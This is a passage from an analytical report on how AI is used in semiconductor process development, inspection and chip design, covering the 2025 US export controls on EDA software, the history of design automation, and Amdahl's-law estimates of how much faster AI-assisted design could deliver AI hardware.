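*AI for IC process technology development* (2023) reports that Lam was already applying the trial's lessons to its own development work, but this is a company statement without results. Some later research still relies on simulation. For example, *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) uses a simulator with similar measures to test another way of choosing etch recipes.

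*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) is the closest follow-up on real products. It covers dicing, in which a laser cuts a finished wafer into chips. The researchers tuned the laser first on bare silicon, then on production wafers with layers of metal and insulating material. They used what the model had learned on bare silicon as its starting assumptions for the production wafers, which gave the algorithm some of the head start that Lam's expert had provided. Experts still decided how much weight to give each measure of quality.

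People can also learn from the algorithm. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes a laboratory experiment on growing films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The researchers extracted a simple rule from the optimiser's results, and a person using it nearly matched the optimiser's best film after 58 runs. The task had only four settings, far fewer than Lam's, so a person could reasonably adjust them one at a time.

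Large factories also use machine learning to keep established processes steady. NVIDIA reports that TSMC reduces hundreds of thousands of process measurements to a smaller set of inputs for its models, and that this has led to a "significant reduction in process variation". NVIDIA's announcement gives no figure for the reduction.

### Inspection and predicted measurements

Inspection machines photograph wafers and flag anything unusual, most of which may be harmless. Suppose a machine flags 10,000 spots, 100 of them harmful. A model that recognises 95% of the harmful spots and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would leave 590 for engineers to review. It would also miss five harmful spots, so the factory has to decide how many misses it can accept. New kinds of defects are a particular problem because the model has no examples of them.

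TSMC uses image-recognition models to classify defects. According to NVIDIA, the models detect nanometre-scale defects better than before and need less relabelling and retraining when the process or the inspection tools change. NVIDIA doesn't give error rates.

Virtual measurement estimates a result, such as the thickness of a film, from the pressure, temperature and gas flow the machine recorded while making it. Measuring every wafer directly would take too long. If a factory measures one wafer in 25, and a machine goes wrong just after a measured one, 24 bad wafers can pass before anyone notices. A model can estimate the result for every wafer. It learns from the wafers the factory does measure and may become inaccurate after a repair or a sensor fault, so the factory still needs regular measurements.

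### What fewer defects are worth

Better inspection raises yield only if engineers use it to find and remove the cause of the defects. A simple formula shows how much that could be worth. If fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has AD of them on average. The chance that it has none is the yield:

Y = e^(−AD)

A large AI accelerator might cover 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², its yield is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. Reducing the defect density to 0.08 raises the yield to about 53%, which gives 17% more working chips from the same wafers. This gain is valuable when factory capacity is short. For a chip of 1 cm², the same improvement raises the yield only from 90% to 92%.

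The formula is a rough guide. Defects often cluster, so several may fall on one chip and none on its neighbours, which makes the yield higher than the formula predicts. Chipmakers can also sell some damaged chips with the faulty parts switched off.

Recent yield reports don't show how much AI has helped. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, reported that TSMC's A14 process was progressing faster than its N2 process had at the same stage. Yields normally rise as engineers gain experience with a new process, so this could have happened without new uses of AI. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported a yield above 98% for CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors together with memory, so even perfect packaging would add only about 2% more finished products.

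### Why factories publish so little

A contract factory has good reasons to keep its yields secret. Customers could use them to infer its costs and negotiate lower prices, and competitors could see how well a new process is working. Detailed process data could also give away recipes that took years to develop. The public therefore often depends on second-hand reports, such as the one behind Shilov's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (2026).

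Much of the remaining information comes from suppliers such as NVIDIA and Siemens, which have a reason to publicise their best results. TSMC's chief executive endorsed NVIDIA's announcement, so TSMC probably finds the software worthwhile. The size of the benefit is uncertain, however, because the announcement omits how TSMC made the comparison.

Factories could run better tests by randomly splitting each batch of wafers, processing half with the AI system's settings and half with the engineers', and comparing the yields. This would separate the effect of AI from the improvement that normally occurs as a new process matures. To protect trade secrets, they could publish only the percentage change in defect density and the number of wafers.

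## Export controls on chip design software

AI design agents mostly run conventional tools, and three companies sell most of those tools. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025), a report for the broker China Galaxy Securities, puts the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at 74% of the world market. All three must follow US export law, so the US government can cut off their foreign customers. It did this to China for several weeks in 2025, which is some evidence of how much chip designers depend on a few suppliers.

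吴 and 胡 forecast a world market for chip design software of $18.3 billion in 2026, and a Chinese market of 22.2 billion yuan (about $3.3 billion), 20% more than in 2025. Chinese suppliers had about a fifth of their home market in mid-2025. Empyrean, the largest of them, had revenue of 1.32 billion yuan in 2025, roughly 7% of the Chinese market that the forecast implies for that year.

### Why the three suppliers are hard to replace

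A tool can lay out a chip only if it has the factory's process design kit, a set of files that describes how the transistors behave and what the manufacturing rules are. Factories prepare and test these files for particular tools, usually those most customers already use. A new supplier has to persuade each factory to do extra work for a handful of customers, and designers have little reason to buy a tool that lacks the kits. Empyrean (华大九天 in Chinese) has avoided part of this problem by developing kits itself. 华大九天 (2026) reports that they cover more than 70% of the processes at Chinese factories.

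The final checks before tape-out require even more trust. If a checking program misses a violation, the designers may find out only when the chips fail, so factories certify particular programs for each process. Empyrean's circuit simulator is certified down to 4 nm, but its program for checking layouts against the manufacturing rules is certified only for 28 nm. The company also says its products cover 80% of the main types of digital design tool, but this figure doesn't show how many of those tools a designer of an advanced chip could rely on.

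Synopsys and Cadence also license circuit blocks, ready-made designs for common jobs such as connecting a processor to memory. Engineers who lose access to a block have to find another supplier or design and test their own.

Customers have also built up decades of scripts, timing constraints and old designs in the formats of their current tools. Replacing the tools one at a time causes further problems because two companies' tools may give different results. If a new placement tool estimates that a signal arrives 5 picoseconds early, but the established timing checker finds it 10 picoseconds late, the placement tool will leave the path unchanged and someone will have to repair it afterwards. 华泰研究's *产品线持续拓宽，EDA 份额提升可期* (2025), a broker's report on Empyrean, argues that a full set of tools from one supplier gives better data compatibility, more consistent accuracy and lower costs. A Chinese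 company that offers most of the tools is therefore still at a disadvantage against a supplier of the full set.

### From the 2022 rule to the 2025 letters

In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule restricting exports of software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches its current on and off, and in this type the gate surrounds the current's path on all sides, which gives it better control. BIS (2022) described the technology as key to processes of 3 nm and below, and pointed to uses in defence and communications satellites. The restriction was narrow, covering only software "specially designed" for such chips (BIS, 2022), and took effect on 14 October 2022.

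BIS went much further in May 2025, using private letters instead of a published rule. On 23 May it told Cadence that it needed a licence to send design software and technology classified under two broad export codes to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reports that the letter cited an unacceptable risk of military use. Siemens received a letter the same day. Synopsys received one on 29 May and responded by suspending its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025). A day earlier, it had confirmed its forecast and told investors that it had heard nothing from BIS, according to Finviz's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*.

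Caixin Global (2025) reported that customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software and that Siemens had stopped downloads and updates there. Customers' existing licences still worked.

BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. Caixin Global (2025) traces the withdrawal to trade talks in London, a call between Presidents Trump and Xi, and a deal under which the United States would cancel restrictive measures. Synopsys (2025) and Cadence (2025) began restoring access. Hemmelgarn (2025) announced the next day that Siemens had resumed sales and support. The restrictions had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. BIS had cited military risk to justify the restrictions but lifted them as part of a trade deal, so Chinese customers have to plan for their possible return in the next dispute.

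### The Cadence case and the rule of 2026

Later in July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to earlier export control violations. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on a US restricted list, through the alias Central South CAD Center. BIS counted 56 unlawful sales or loans between 2015 and 2020. After Cadence ended that relationship, it agreed to assign the contracts to Phytium, another company with links to the university, and BIS counted two more violations. Bacic (2025), in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*, valued the sales at $45.3 million. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

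The case suggests that a well-funded military university still wanted American tools five years after it first needed an alias to get them. It also shows that a restricted customer could obtain the tools for years, so past controls cut off supply less completely than the formal rules imply.

The main new rule of 2026 concerns chips rather than design software. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and mostly restricts the supply of advanced AI chips to certain countries and data centres, but it also affects chip designers. A factory that makes an advanced logic chip for a designer without US approval must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that some designers now have fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending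 on where they or their parent companies are based. A Chinese company may therefore be unable to get its chip made abroad even if it has all the design tools it needs.

### What the stoppage did to sales

The direct cost to the American vendors was probably small. China provides roughly 12% of Synopsys's annual revenue, according to Finviz. If Synopsys had lost all its Chinese revenue for 34 days and never recovered any of it, the loss would have been about 1.1% of a year's revenue. This estimate excludes any projects that customers delayed or moved to other suppliers.

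Later results don't show a lasting decline, but they don't rule out lost business in China. Chang (2026), in *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook*, reported that Synopsys's quarterly revenue rose 42.4% to $2.48 billion as the AI boom increased spending on chips. Part of the growth came from Ansys, the simulation software company it bought in July 2025. This growth would make a loss of a few percent in China hard to see.

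If Chinese designers had rushed to buy domestic tools, Empyrean's sales should have jumped. The table uses the company's accounts, its 2025 quarterly results from 华泰研究 (2025) and its latest results from 东方财富网's *华大九天：第三季度归母净利润7199.81万元 同比增长1101.5%* (2026).

| Period | Empyrean's revenue (million yuan) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 1,222 | +21% |
| First half of 2025 | 502 | +13% |
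| Third quarter of 2025 | 303 | +1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 520 | +9% |
| First half of 2026 | 566 | +13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 394 | +30% |

The leading Chinese supplier's growth almost stopped in the quarter after the letters, and its growth for 2025 was less than half the 2024 rate. The export stoppage therefore did not cause a quick switch to that supplier. Smaller Chinese companies may have gained, and customers may have started trials that took a year or more to lead to purchases.

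The 30% growth in late 2026 could be a delayed effect of this kind, but the details are less impressive. A broker's note by 浦 and 陈 (2026), *华大九天(301269)：26Q3业绩明显加速 数字全流程与AI产品布局日益完善*, reports that Empyrean's software sales grew only 4.9% in the first half of 2026, while its technical services grew 53.9%. They infer from a rise in the profit margin that software sales picked up in the third quarter. Net profit that quarter was 72 million yuan, but "other income", mainly tax refunds and project subsidies, came to 67 million. The company's results therefore still depend heavily on government support.

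### Why a few weeks show little about a longer ban

Chip designers could work through most of a 40-day stoppage with the software they already had. A longer ban would disrupt more of their work as licences expired. If licences last three years and their expiry dates are spread evenly, a ban on renewals would leave about 4% of them expired after 40 days, a third after a year and all of them after three years.

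An old version of the software can keep working for a process it already supports, but a new process may need new kits and tool versions. The damage would therefore be greatest for designers moving to a more advanced process, for whom Empyrean's 28 nm layout checker is also least adequate.

A long ban would also help Chinese suppliers by giving them customers with no alternative. Those customers would report bugs, and factories would have a stronger reason to certify domestic tools. Much of that pressure disappeared when the American tools became available again after 40 days. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China's technological progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. The 2025 stoppage was too short to test either claim for design software.

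### How AI could loosen the hold

AI agents could make it cheaper to write competing tools. Yu and Ren's agents, for example, improved an open-source synthesis program for about $2,400 in model costs. Lower costs would matter most to a company like Empyrean, which spent 630 million yuan, about two thirds of its revenue, on research and development in the first nine months of 2026 (苏 and 刘, 2026, *华大九天(301269)：Q3营收增长提速 发布AI平台*).

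Agents could also translate a customer's old scripts for a new supplier's tools. Engineers can check the translation by running the same design through both sets of tools and comparing the results. In the PDAGENT-BENCH tests, however, the best models wrote fewer than half of the layout scripts correctly, even for the widely used Synopsys and Cadence tools. The models would probably do worse on a Chinese tool with less public documentation, unless its supplier trained them on it.

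Experienced engineers are scarce, and AI might replace some of their expertise. Empyrean's Liu Weiping told 中国证券报 (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper, that AI can learn and preserve senior engineers' unwritten experience, and that agents may eventually run the design process. China does not need American language models for this. 苏 and 刘 report that Empyrean built its AI platform, .aix, on Chinese open models, and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did very well on public tests of hardware code. Chinese researchers also designed the QiMeng processors.

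### Why AI could strengthen it

Today's AI agents still depend on the older design tools, which gives the companies that own those tools an advantage. An engineer might run one layout overnight, while an agent might run 50 at once, so a customer with agents may need more licences. Empyrean's platform also relies on existing tools, using the company's own certified programs to check what the AI produces. The AI can make those programs more useful, but it doesn't supply the tools Empyrean lacks.

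Established vendors also have the best training data, including decades of customers' problems and detailed knowledge of how their own tools behave. Synopsys is combining this with OpenAI's models in GPT-Synopsys. It is now looking for Chinese AI laboratories to help it develop similar tools for China, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia. Synopsys's product chief, Ravi Subramanian, argues that chip companies need such tools because they now have to complete a design within a year. If he is right, customers will be even less willing to try an unfamiliar supplier. According to the same article, many people think AI could replace design software altogether, but Synopsys expects its revenue to grow by 15% in its 2027 financial year.

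Empyrean's recent deals suggest that AI agents cannot yet write the design tools the company lacks. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) reports that it plans to pay about $32.9 million for control of Easy-Logic, which specialises in logic optimisation. It has also invested in a company that makes placement and routing software. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) says the deals are also meant to fill a gap in verification. Acquisitions bring customers and experienced staff, so Empyrean might buy companies even if agents could write good software. But if agents could already produce a competitive placement tool for a few thousand dollars, it would be hard to justify paying $32.9 million for a narrower product.

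Empyrean's own AI products so far handle smaller tasks. They include a coding assistant, a program that predicts the shapes printed on a wafer with an average error below 2 nm, and one that removes 98% of certain false alarms when checking display panels. These could save engineers time without changing which company's tools they use to design an advanced processor.

AI will probably reduce dependence on the vendors for scripts and routine engineering sooner than for the final checks. An equivalence checker can prove that a synthesis tool preserved a circuit's logic, but no comparable proof exists for a program that predicts whether a layout will work in a particular factory. Developers of such a program need the factory's confidential data and measurements from finished chips. Chinese suppliers can get these from Chinese factories, but only for the processes those factories run.

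## What earlier waves of design automation did to time and cost

The tools that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell today grew out of several earlier waves of automation. Each wave saved labour on part of the design process and created new work elsewhere. Chip companies used much of the saved labour to design bigger chips instead of finishing the same chips sooner.

### From drawings to code

In the early 1970s, draughtsmen drew the shapes of every transistor and wire at a large scale, technicians cut them out of plastic film, and colleagues checked the result by eye. The first computer tools were drawing aids that eliminated the cutting, but people still had to enter the shapes.

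SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, calculates a circuit's voltages and currents over time. Engineers had often built trial circuits from separate parts and measured them, and SPICE eliminated much of this work. It also created new work, because someone had to describe each factory's transistors mathematically and engineers had to decide which conditions to simulate.

Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's 1980 textbook made layout easier to learn. It expressed the manufacturing rules as multiples of one length, λ. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide, whatever λ was at a given factory. Designers no longer needed a process specialist's knowledge to draw a chip, and a service called MOSIS arranged for their designs to be manufactured. This created more design work, because many more people, including students, could now attempt it.

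Automatic placement and routing took over the drawing of most wires. Gajski (2004), a design automation researcher, credits standard cells with ending the era when everyone was a layout designer. The change was gradual. In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), Seitz still describes designers at Intel and Motorola sitting in front of pictures of layouts, each showing 1/6,400 of a chip. Automation also created new work, because engineers had to learn to tune the programs. According to a post on Cadence's community site, a modern placement and routing tool has more than ten thousand combinations of commands and options. AI optimisers such as DSO.ai now automate some of this tuning.

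Logic synthesis replaced the drawing of gates. Sangiovanni Vincentelli, a Berkeley professor who helped found Cadence and Synopsys, dates Synopsys and its automatic synthesis to 1987. According to Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, Intel had worked with his group on one of the first industrial design flows built around synthesis. The company needed it because each generation of its processors had about four times as many transistors as the last.

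Engineers now wrote RTL code, and they had far more logic to check. In the early 1990s, Intel used emulation to boot operating systems and run real programs on the Pentium processor's design before manufacturing it. Koe, who presented the work for Intel, called this an industry first and said processors had become too complex to validate adequately at chip level.

The last wave was the reuse of ready-made blocks. Engineers no longer had to design the same processor core or memory controller again, but they did have to choose blocks, connect them and test the combination. Gajski listed the trade in these blocks among the field's flops, describing it as a flea market without standards. The industry's own roadmap, however, attributes a larger gain to reuse than to any tool.

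### The roadmap's cost estimates

The best-known figures for the value of design tools come from the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a joint planning document of the chip industry. The 2011 edition repeated the analysis for a larger chip.

| Edition | Logic gates in the chip | Hardware design cost | Cost without the tool improvements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
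| 2001 | 3 million | $15.1 million | $342 million | 23 |
| 2011 | 48.9 million | $25.7 million | $7,708 million | 300 |

Both estimates use the same simple model:

design cost = (gates in the chip ÷ gates per designer per year) × yearly cost of a designer and tools

The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest supplied the productivity figures, which start at 4,000 gates per designer in 1990. In the model, an engineer costs $181,568 in 1990 and the engineer's tools cost $99,301, and these costs rise by 5% and 3.9% a year. By 2001 they total about $462,000. At the 2001 productivity of 91,000 gates per designer, the 3-million-gate chip takes 33 designer-years and costs about $15 million. At the 1990 rate, it would take 750 designer-years and cost about $346 million, close to the published figure.

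The cost "without" improvements is therefore what it would cost to design a new chip with 1990 methods. The 2011 chip would have taken more than 12,000 designer-years, which no company would have paid for on one consumer product. Both editions of the ITRS note that companies would instead have settled for less valuable designs. The $7.7 billion measures how much design methods had improved, rather than money anyone saved.

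The 2011 edition attributes the 300-fold gain to these steps:

| Year | Change | Gain | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Placement and routing move to the design team | 39% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from code to layout | 64% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 39% | 56,000 |
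| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 64% | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 38% | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Design at a level above RTL code | 60% | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 200% | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on a chip | 100% | 1,200,000 |

The three kinds of reuse together multiply output by about 18, and everything else combined multiplies it by about 16. The gain in the 1993 row is partly a transfer of work from the chip manufacturer to the design team. The 1995 row describes a different kind of engineer, not a new program. The measure also overstates the gain from reuse, because a designer who drops in a finished block gets credit for all its gates.

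It is doubtful that anyone measured all these gains. The 2001 edition forecast gains of 37.5% for 2003 and 60% for 2005, and the 2011 edition lists the same gains as achieved. But it credits the 2003 gain to a different innovation and moves the one originally forecast, an "intelligent testbench", to 2012, again with a gain of 37.5%. The 2011 edition seems to have reported the forecasts as results without a new measurement. A Japanese industry group had also estimated productivity in 1999 at six to twelve times the Gartner/Dataquest figure. By 2011 chip designers were complaining about the cost chart, and several said it came from one company's inputs and a single design, according to Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011).

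The general direction is still credible. Between the two editions, the example chip grew 16-fold while its hardware design cost rose by 70%, so the cost per gate fell by about 90%. The 2011 chip also needed $14.1 million of software on top of its hardware design cost.

### The productivity gap that did not open

In the 1990s, the chip industry's great fear was that engineers would be unable to use all the transistors factories could print. *Large Chip Methodology* (1986), a paper with an Intel co-author, had already warned that complexity was testing designers' ability to use dense silicon. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), transistors per leading chip were growing by 58% a year and output per designer by 21%. At those rates, a project needed about 30% more designers each year (1.58 ÷ 1.21 = 1.31). Teams of more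 than 250 to 300 people were already becoming hard to manage.

These growth rates are less precise than they look. The first, 58% a year, is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. The roadmap gives 21% as the historical rate for processors without describing a sample of projects. Spencer, who led the industry research consortium SEMATECH, used 60% and 20%. The chart in *Engines of Progress* comes from a March 1996 strategic review, and Spencer describes the gap as the consensus of a group of experts. In a later talk, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, Harry Foster, who runs the Siemens verification survey, introduced similar rates with the words "Let's assume".

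The forecast number of designers depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. If transistors per chip grew 58% a year and designer productivity grew 21%, a project would need 14 times as many designers after ten years. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, recalls the rates in SEMATECH's warning as 40% and 20%, which would mean fewer than five times as many. Transistor count is also a poor measure of design work, since a memory repeats one small pattern millions of times. Numetrics, which sold a competing measure of complexity, found that transistor count explained only about a tenth of the variation in effort between projects.

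Foster concluded that the industry never felt the effects of the predicted gap. His later chart in *Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster, 2017) overstates the growth in design productivity. It shows an increase of five orders of magnitude since 1985, but it compares the number of engineers with the number of transistors *produced*, so a factory that makes a million more copies of an old chip raises the figure without any design work.

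### Did teams and schedules shrink?

There is less direct evidence on team sizes and schedules than on costs, and most of it comes from surveys by a tool vendor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, which covers the 2020 Siemens survey, found that designs had grown, design time had shortened and team sizes had stayed roughly flat. It credits larger reused blocks as well as better tools. Flat team sizes are far from the 14-fold growth implied by the 1997 figures, though automation might have been expected to shrink teams.

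Within those teams, the work shifted towards verification. By 2001, according to the ITRS, microprocessor projects had two verification engineers for every designer. Siemens reported that from 2016 to 2020, demand for design engineers on automotive chips rose by 6% a year and demand for verification engineers by 13% a year. Over four years at those rates, demand would have grown by about 26% for design engineers and 63% for verification engineers.

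The Semiconductor Industry Association aimed to cut design cycles from their 1997 length by 25% by 2001 and by 55% by 2012. The 2001 ITRS was less ambitious, projecting a fall from 12 months in 2001 to nine in 2016. Its planners expected each designer's annual output to rise 98-fold over those 15 years, from 1.2 million logic transistors to 117 million, but the cycle to shorten by only a quarter because chips would grow almost as fast.

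### Silicon compilers

Some earlier projects were supposed to remove engineers from most of the design process. The silicon compilers of the 1980s were programs meant to turn a high-level description of a chip directly into a layout, much as a software compiler turns a program into machine instructions.

Silicon compilers mostly lost to ordinary design methods. In *DATE*, Tech Design Forum's report on a 2013 discussion, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli says this was because the chips came out too big and were hard to debug. He thought the compilers lacked optimisation. Antun Domic of Synopsys makes the same point in EDACafe (2013), recalling that researchers at the time emphasised automation and completing a design over algorithms that minimise logic or compact a layout. Both men had a stake in the companies that won by selling optimisation, but Gajski's list supports their account of the outcome,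 with silicon compilation among the flops and logic synthesis among the successes.

Synthesis automated a smaller step. Engineers still decided what happened in each clock cycle, and the program searched for a good circuit to implement it. If the circuit was too slow, engineers could trace the problem to part of their code.

### Layout in 24 hours

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried again in 2018 with a programme called IDEA, which aimed to produce a layout in 24 hours without human involvement. Kahng (2026) counts 12 IDEA projects. The best known is OpenROAD, led by Kahng at UC San Diego, which initially received $11.3 million over four years (UC San Diego, 2018).

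A UC San Diego project poster cites vision chips whose layout had taken a University of Michigan team more than ten weeks. The project promised layout in one day, with no human involvement and no loss of power, performance or area. The plan was to split the design into many small problems, search for solutions in parallel on cloud computers, restrict the permitted layouts and use machine learning to predict how the tools would behave. In its OpenROAD (2018) slides, the UC San Diego team warned that training data are "small and expensive" and that humans "are in the loop for good reasons!"

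OpenROAD quickly produced its first results, a 130 nm tape-out in May 2020 and, two months later, a 12 nm layout that broke no manufacturing rules, according to Kahng and Spyrou in *The OpenROAD Project*. DARPA's funding, which totaled $17.2 million, ended in December 2023. UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success* says that the project met its goal and that users can get a manufacturable layout within 24 hours. By then, factories had made chips designed with OpenROAD in processes from 180 to 12 nm, and the prototyping company Efabless had attributed 500 tape-outs to the tool. The start-up Precision Innovations now sells products based on it, according to Liberty (2024) in *OpenROAD Update*.

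OpenROAD has most clearly succeeded in widening access. A commercial licence can cost up to $1 million a year, while students, start-ups and researchers can use OpenROAD free of charge, and several placement benchmarks now used to test AI methods depend on it. It is less certain that OpenROAD delivers the equal quality that was promised. The university's account does not compare its layouts with commercial ones, or state the largest design it can finish in 24 hours. Its most advanced process, 12 nm, is several generations behind those used for leading AI accelerators. IDEA achieved fast, largely automatic layout for modest chips, but did not show that it could replace the engineers who lay out the most demanding ones.

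### What carries over to AI agents

Earlier placement, routing and synthesis programs automated steps with a defined input and output, and left engineers with more code to write and more bugs to find. Language-model agents now do some of that writing and debugging, so the saved labour is less likely to shift to those tasks. It could shift to specification and review instead. At Verkor, human review soon became the main bottleneck.

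The silicon compilers' failure is a warning for start-ups that want customers to describe a task and receive a chip. An automatic design has to compete with a good manual one on speed, power and area. Agents have an advantage over the compilers because they write ordinary RTL that engineers can read, and they can pass it to mature optimisers. But an optimiser cannot fix a poor architecture, as Kimi K3's correct but slow first encryption accelerator showed.

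Reuse will probably stay important, since agents also do better when they adapt a working accelerator than when they build one from scratch. But agents could also make reuse less attractive, because if a new block costs almost nothing to write, a company may prefer a custom version. It will then have to verify a block it could have bought already tested.

The limit on team size is the part of this history least likely to repeat. Planners in 1997 worried about hiring and managing hundreds of engineers, but a company with enough computing power can start another hundred AI agents in minutes. Companies may also use the savings differently this time. Cadence says some companies already design several times as many chips a year as before, which suggests that some of the savings will go into a greater variety of chips, each with its own verification and manufacturing costs.

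## Models of how much faster design would speed up AI hardware

If AI helps companies finish better accelerators sooner, those accelerators can train and run better AI, which can then help design the next ones. OpenAI made this argument when it announced its Jalapeño chip, and added that better models bring in more customers, whose payments finance more hardware. How fast this cycle could go depends on how much of the time and cost of new hardware goes into design.

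### The feedback argument

The argument depends on three premises: better AI produces better chips, or the same chips sooner; better chips make computing cheaper; and cheaper computing leads to better AI.

Evidence for the first premise is mixed. AI has made some circuits smaller and can write working RTL code, but no company has published a controlled comparison showing how many months AI saves on a project.

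A long record supports the second premise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares NVIDIA's GB300 with the company's P100 from 2016. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. Design accounts for only part of this gain, since factories can also print much smaller transistors than in 2016. Profit margins also affect prices. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's high margins make its GPUs worse value than some custom chips, and Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's lower margins. Cheaper design could therefore lower prices by letting more companies compete with NVIDIA, even if their chips were no better.

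More computing power helps AI research because researchers can run more experiments and more copies of an AI system can work at once, but other inputs could run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can also learn from data they generate themselves, which works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

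Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have long powered better chip design tools. But people did most of the design work, so faster computers sped up only part of it. If AI takes over most of that work, each improvement in hardware could speed up a much larger share of the next chip's design.

### Better designs, better factories and more chips

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguished three feedback loops, in which AI can improve AI software, improve chip technology or increase chip production. Chip technology includes both designs and manufacturing processes. A company can send a new design to an existing factory, but a new process takes years of development and often new machines. Increasing chip production requires more factories, memory and electricity.

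AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, two years' gains would arrive in one, and efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.35², or 1.82. Total computing power would then grow about threefold a year. After three years, it would be 27 times its starting level instead of 11 times. Faster circuit design alone would probably not produce this difference, because much of the efficiency gain comes from new manufacturing processes.

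Recent sales show how much growth in AI computing power depends on producing more chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, so the average chip was only about 21% more powerful.

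Measuring arithmetic alone can understate the gains from a better architecture. Epoch AI also estimates the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How far faster design shortens the wait

When a new method speeds up one part of a process, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

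1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster the part becomes. This formula is Amdahl's law.

OpenAI counts nine months from Jalapeño's initial design to its tape-out in November 2025. It planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. Design therefore takes up 9 of the 22 months, so p is about 0.41. If AI had made the design work twice as fast, the overall speedup would be 1/(0.59 + 0.41/2), or about 1.26.

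| Speed of design | Months to first deployment | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 times as fast | 17.5 | 1.26 |
| 4 times as fast | 15.3 | 1.44 |
| 10 times as fast | 13.9 | 1.58 |
| Instant | 13.0 | 1.69 |

Even instant design would therefore have delivered the first chips only about 1.7 times as fast. Designing ten times as fast would have achieved most of that gain, since going from there to instant design would have saved less than another month.

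The limit of 1.7 applies to a project that was already quick. Tom's Hardware says designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes 18 to 24 months, and suggests that Broadcom's extensive reuse of its own circuits also helped shorten Jalapeño's development. Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for more than 18 months by October 2025, so some of the work may predate the nine months.

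The result also depends on where the measured period ends. Most of Jalapeño's planned production comes in late 2027, about two years after tape-out, and a handful of early chips adds little computing power. But an experienced company can complete the later stages faster. Shan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Rubin taped out in October 2025 and that the first systems were starting to reach customers in late August 2026, about ten months later.

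| Starting and finishing points | Design (months) | After tape-out (months) | Limit with instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count, to first deployment | 9 | 13 | 1.7 |
| From first hiring to first deployment | 16 | 13 | 2.2 |
| A typical two-year design, then Jalapeño's schedule | 24 | 13 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI's count, then Rubin's schedule | 9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's count, to large-scale production | 9 | 24 | 1.4 |

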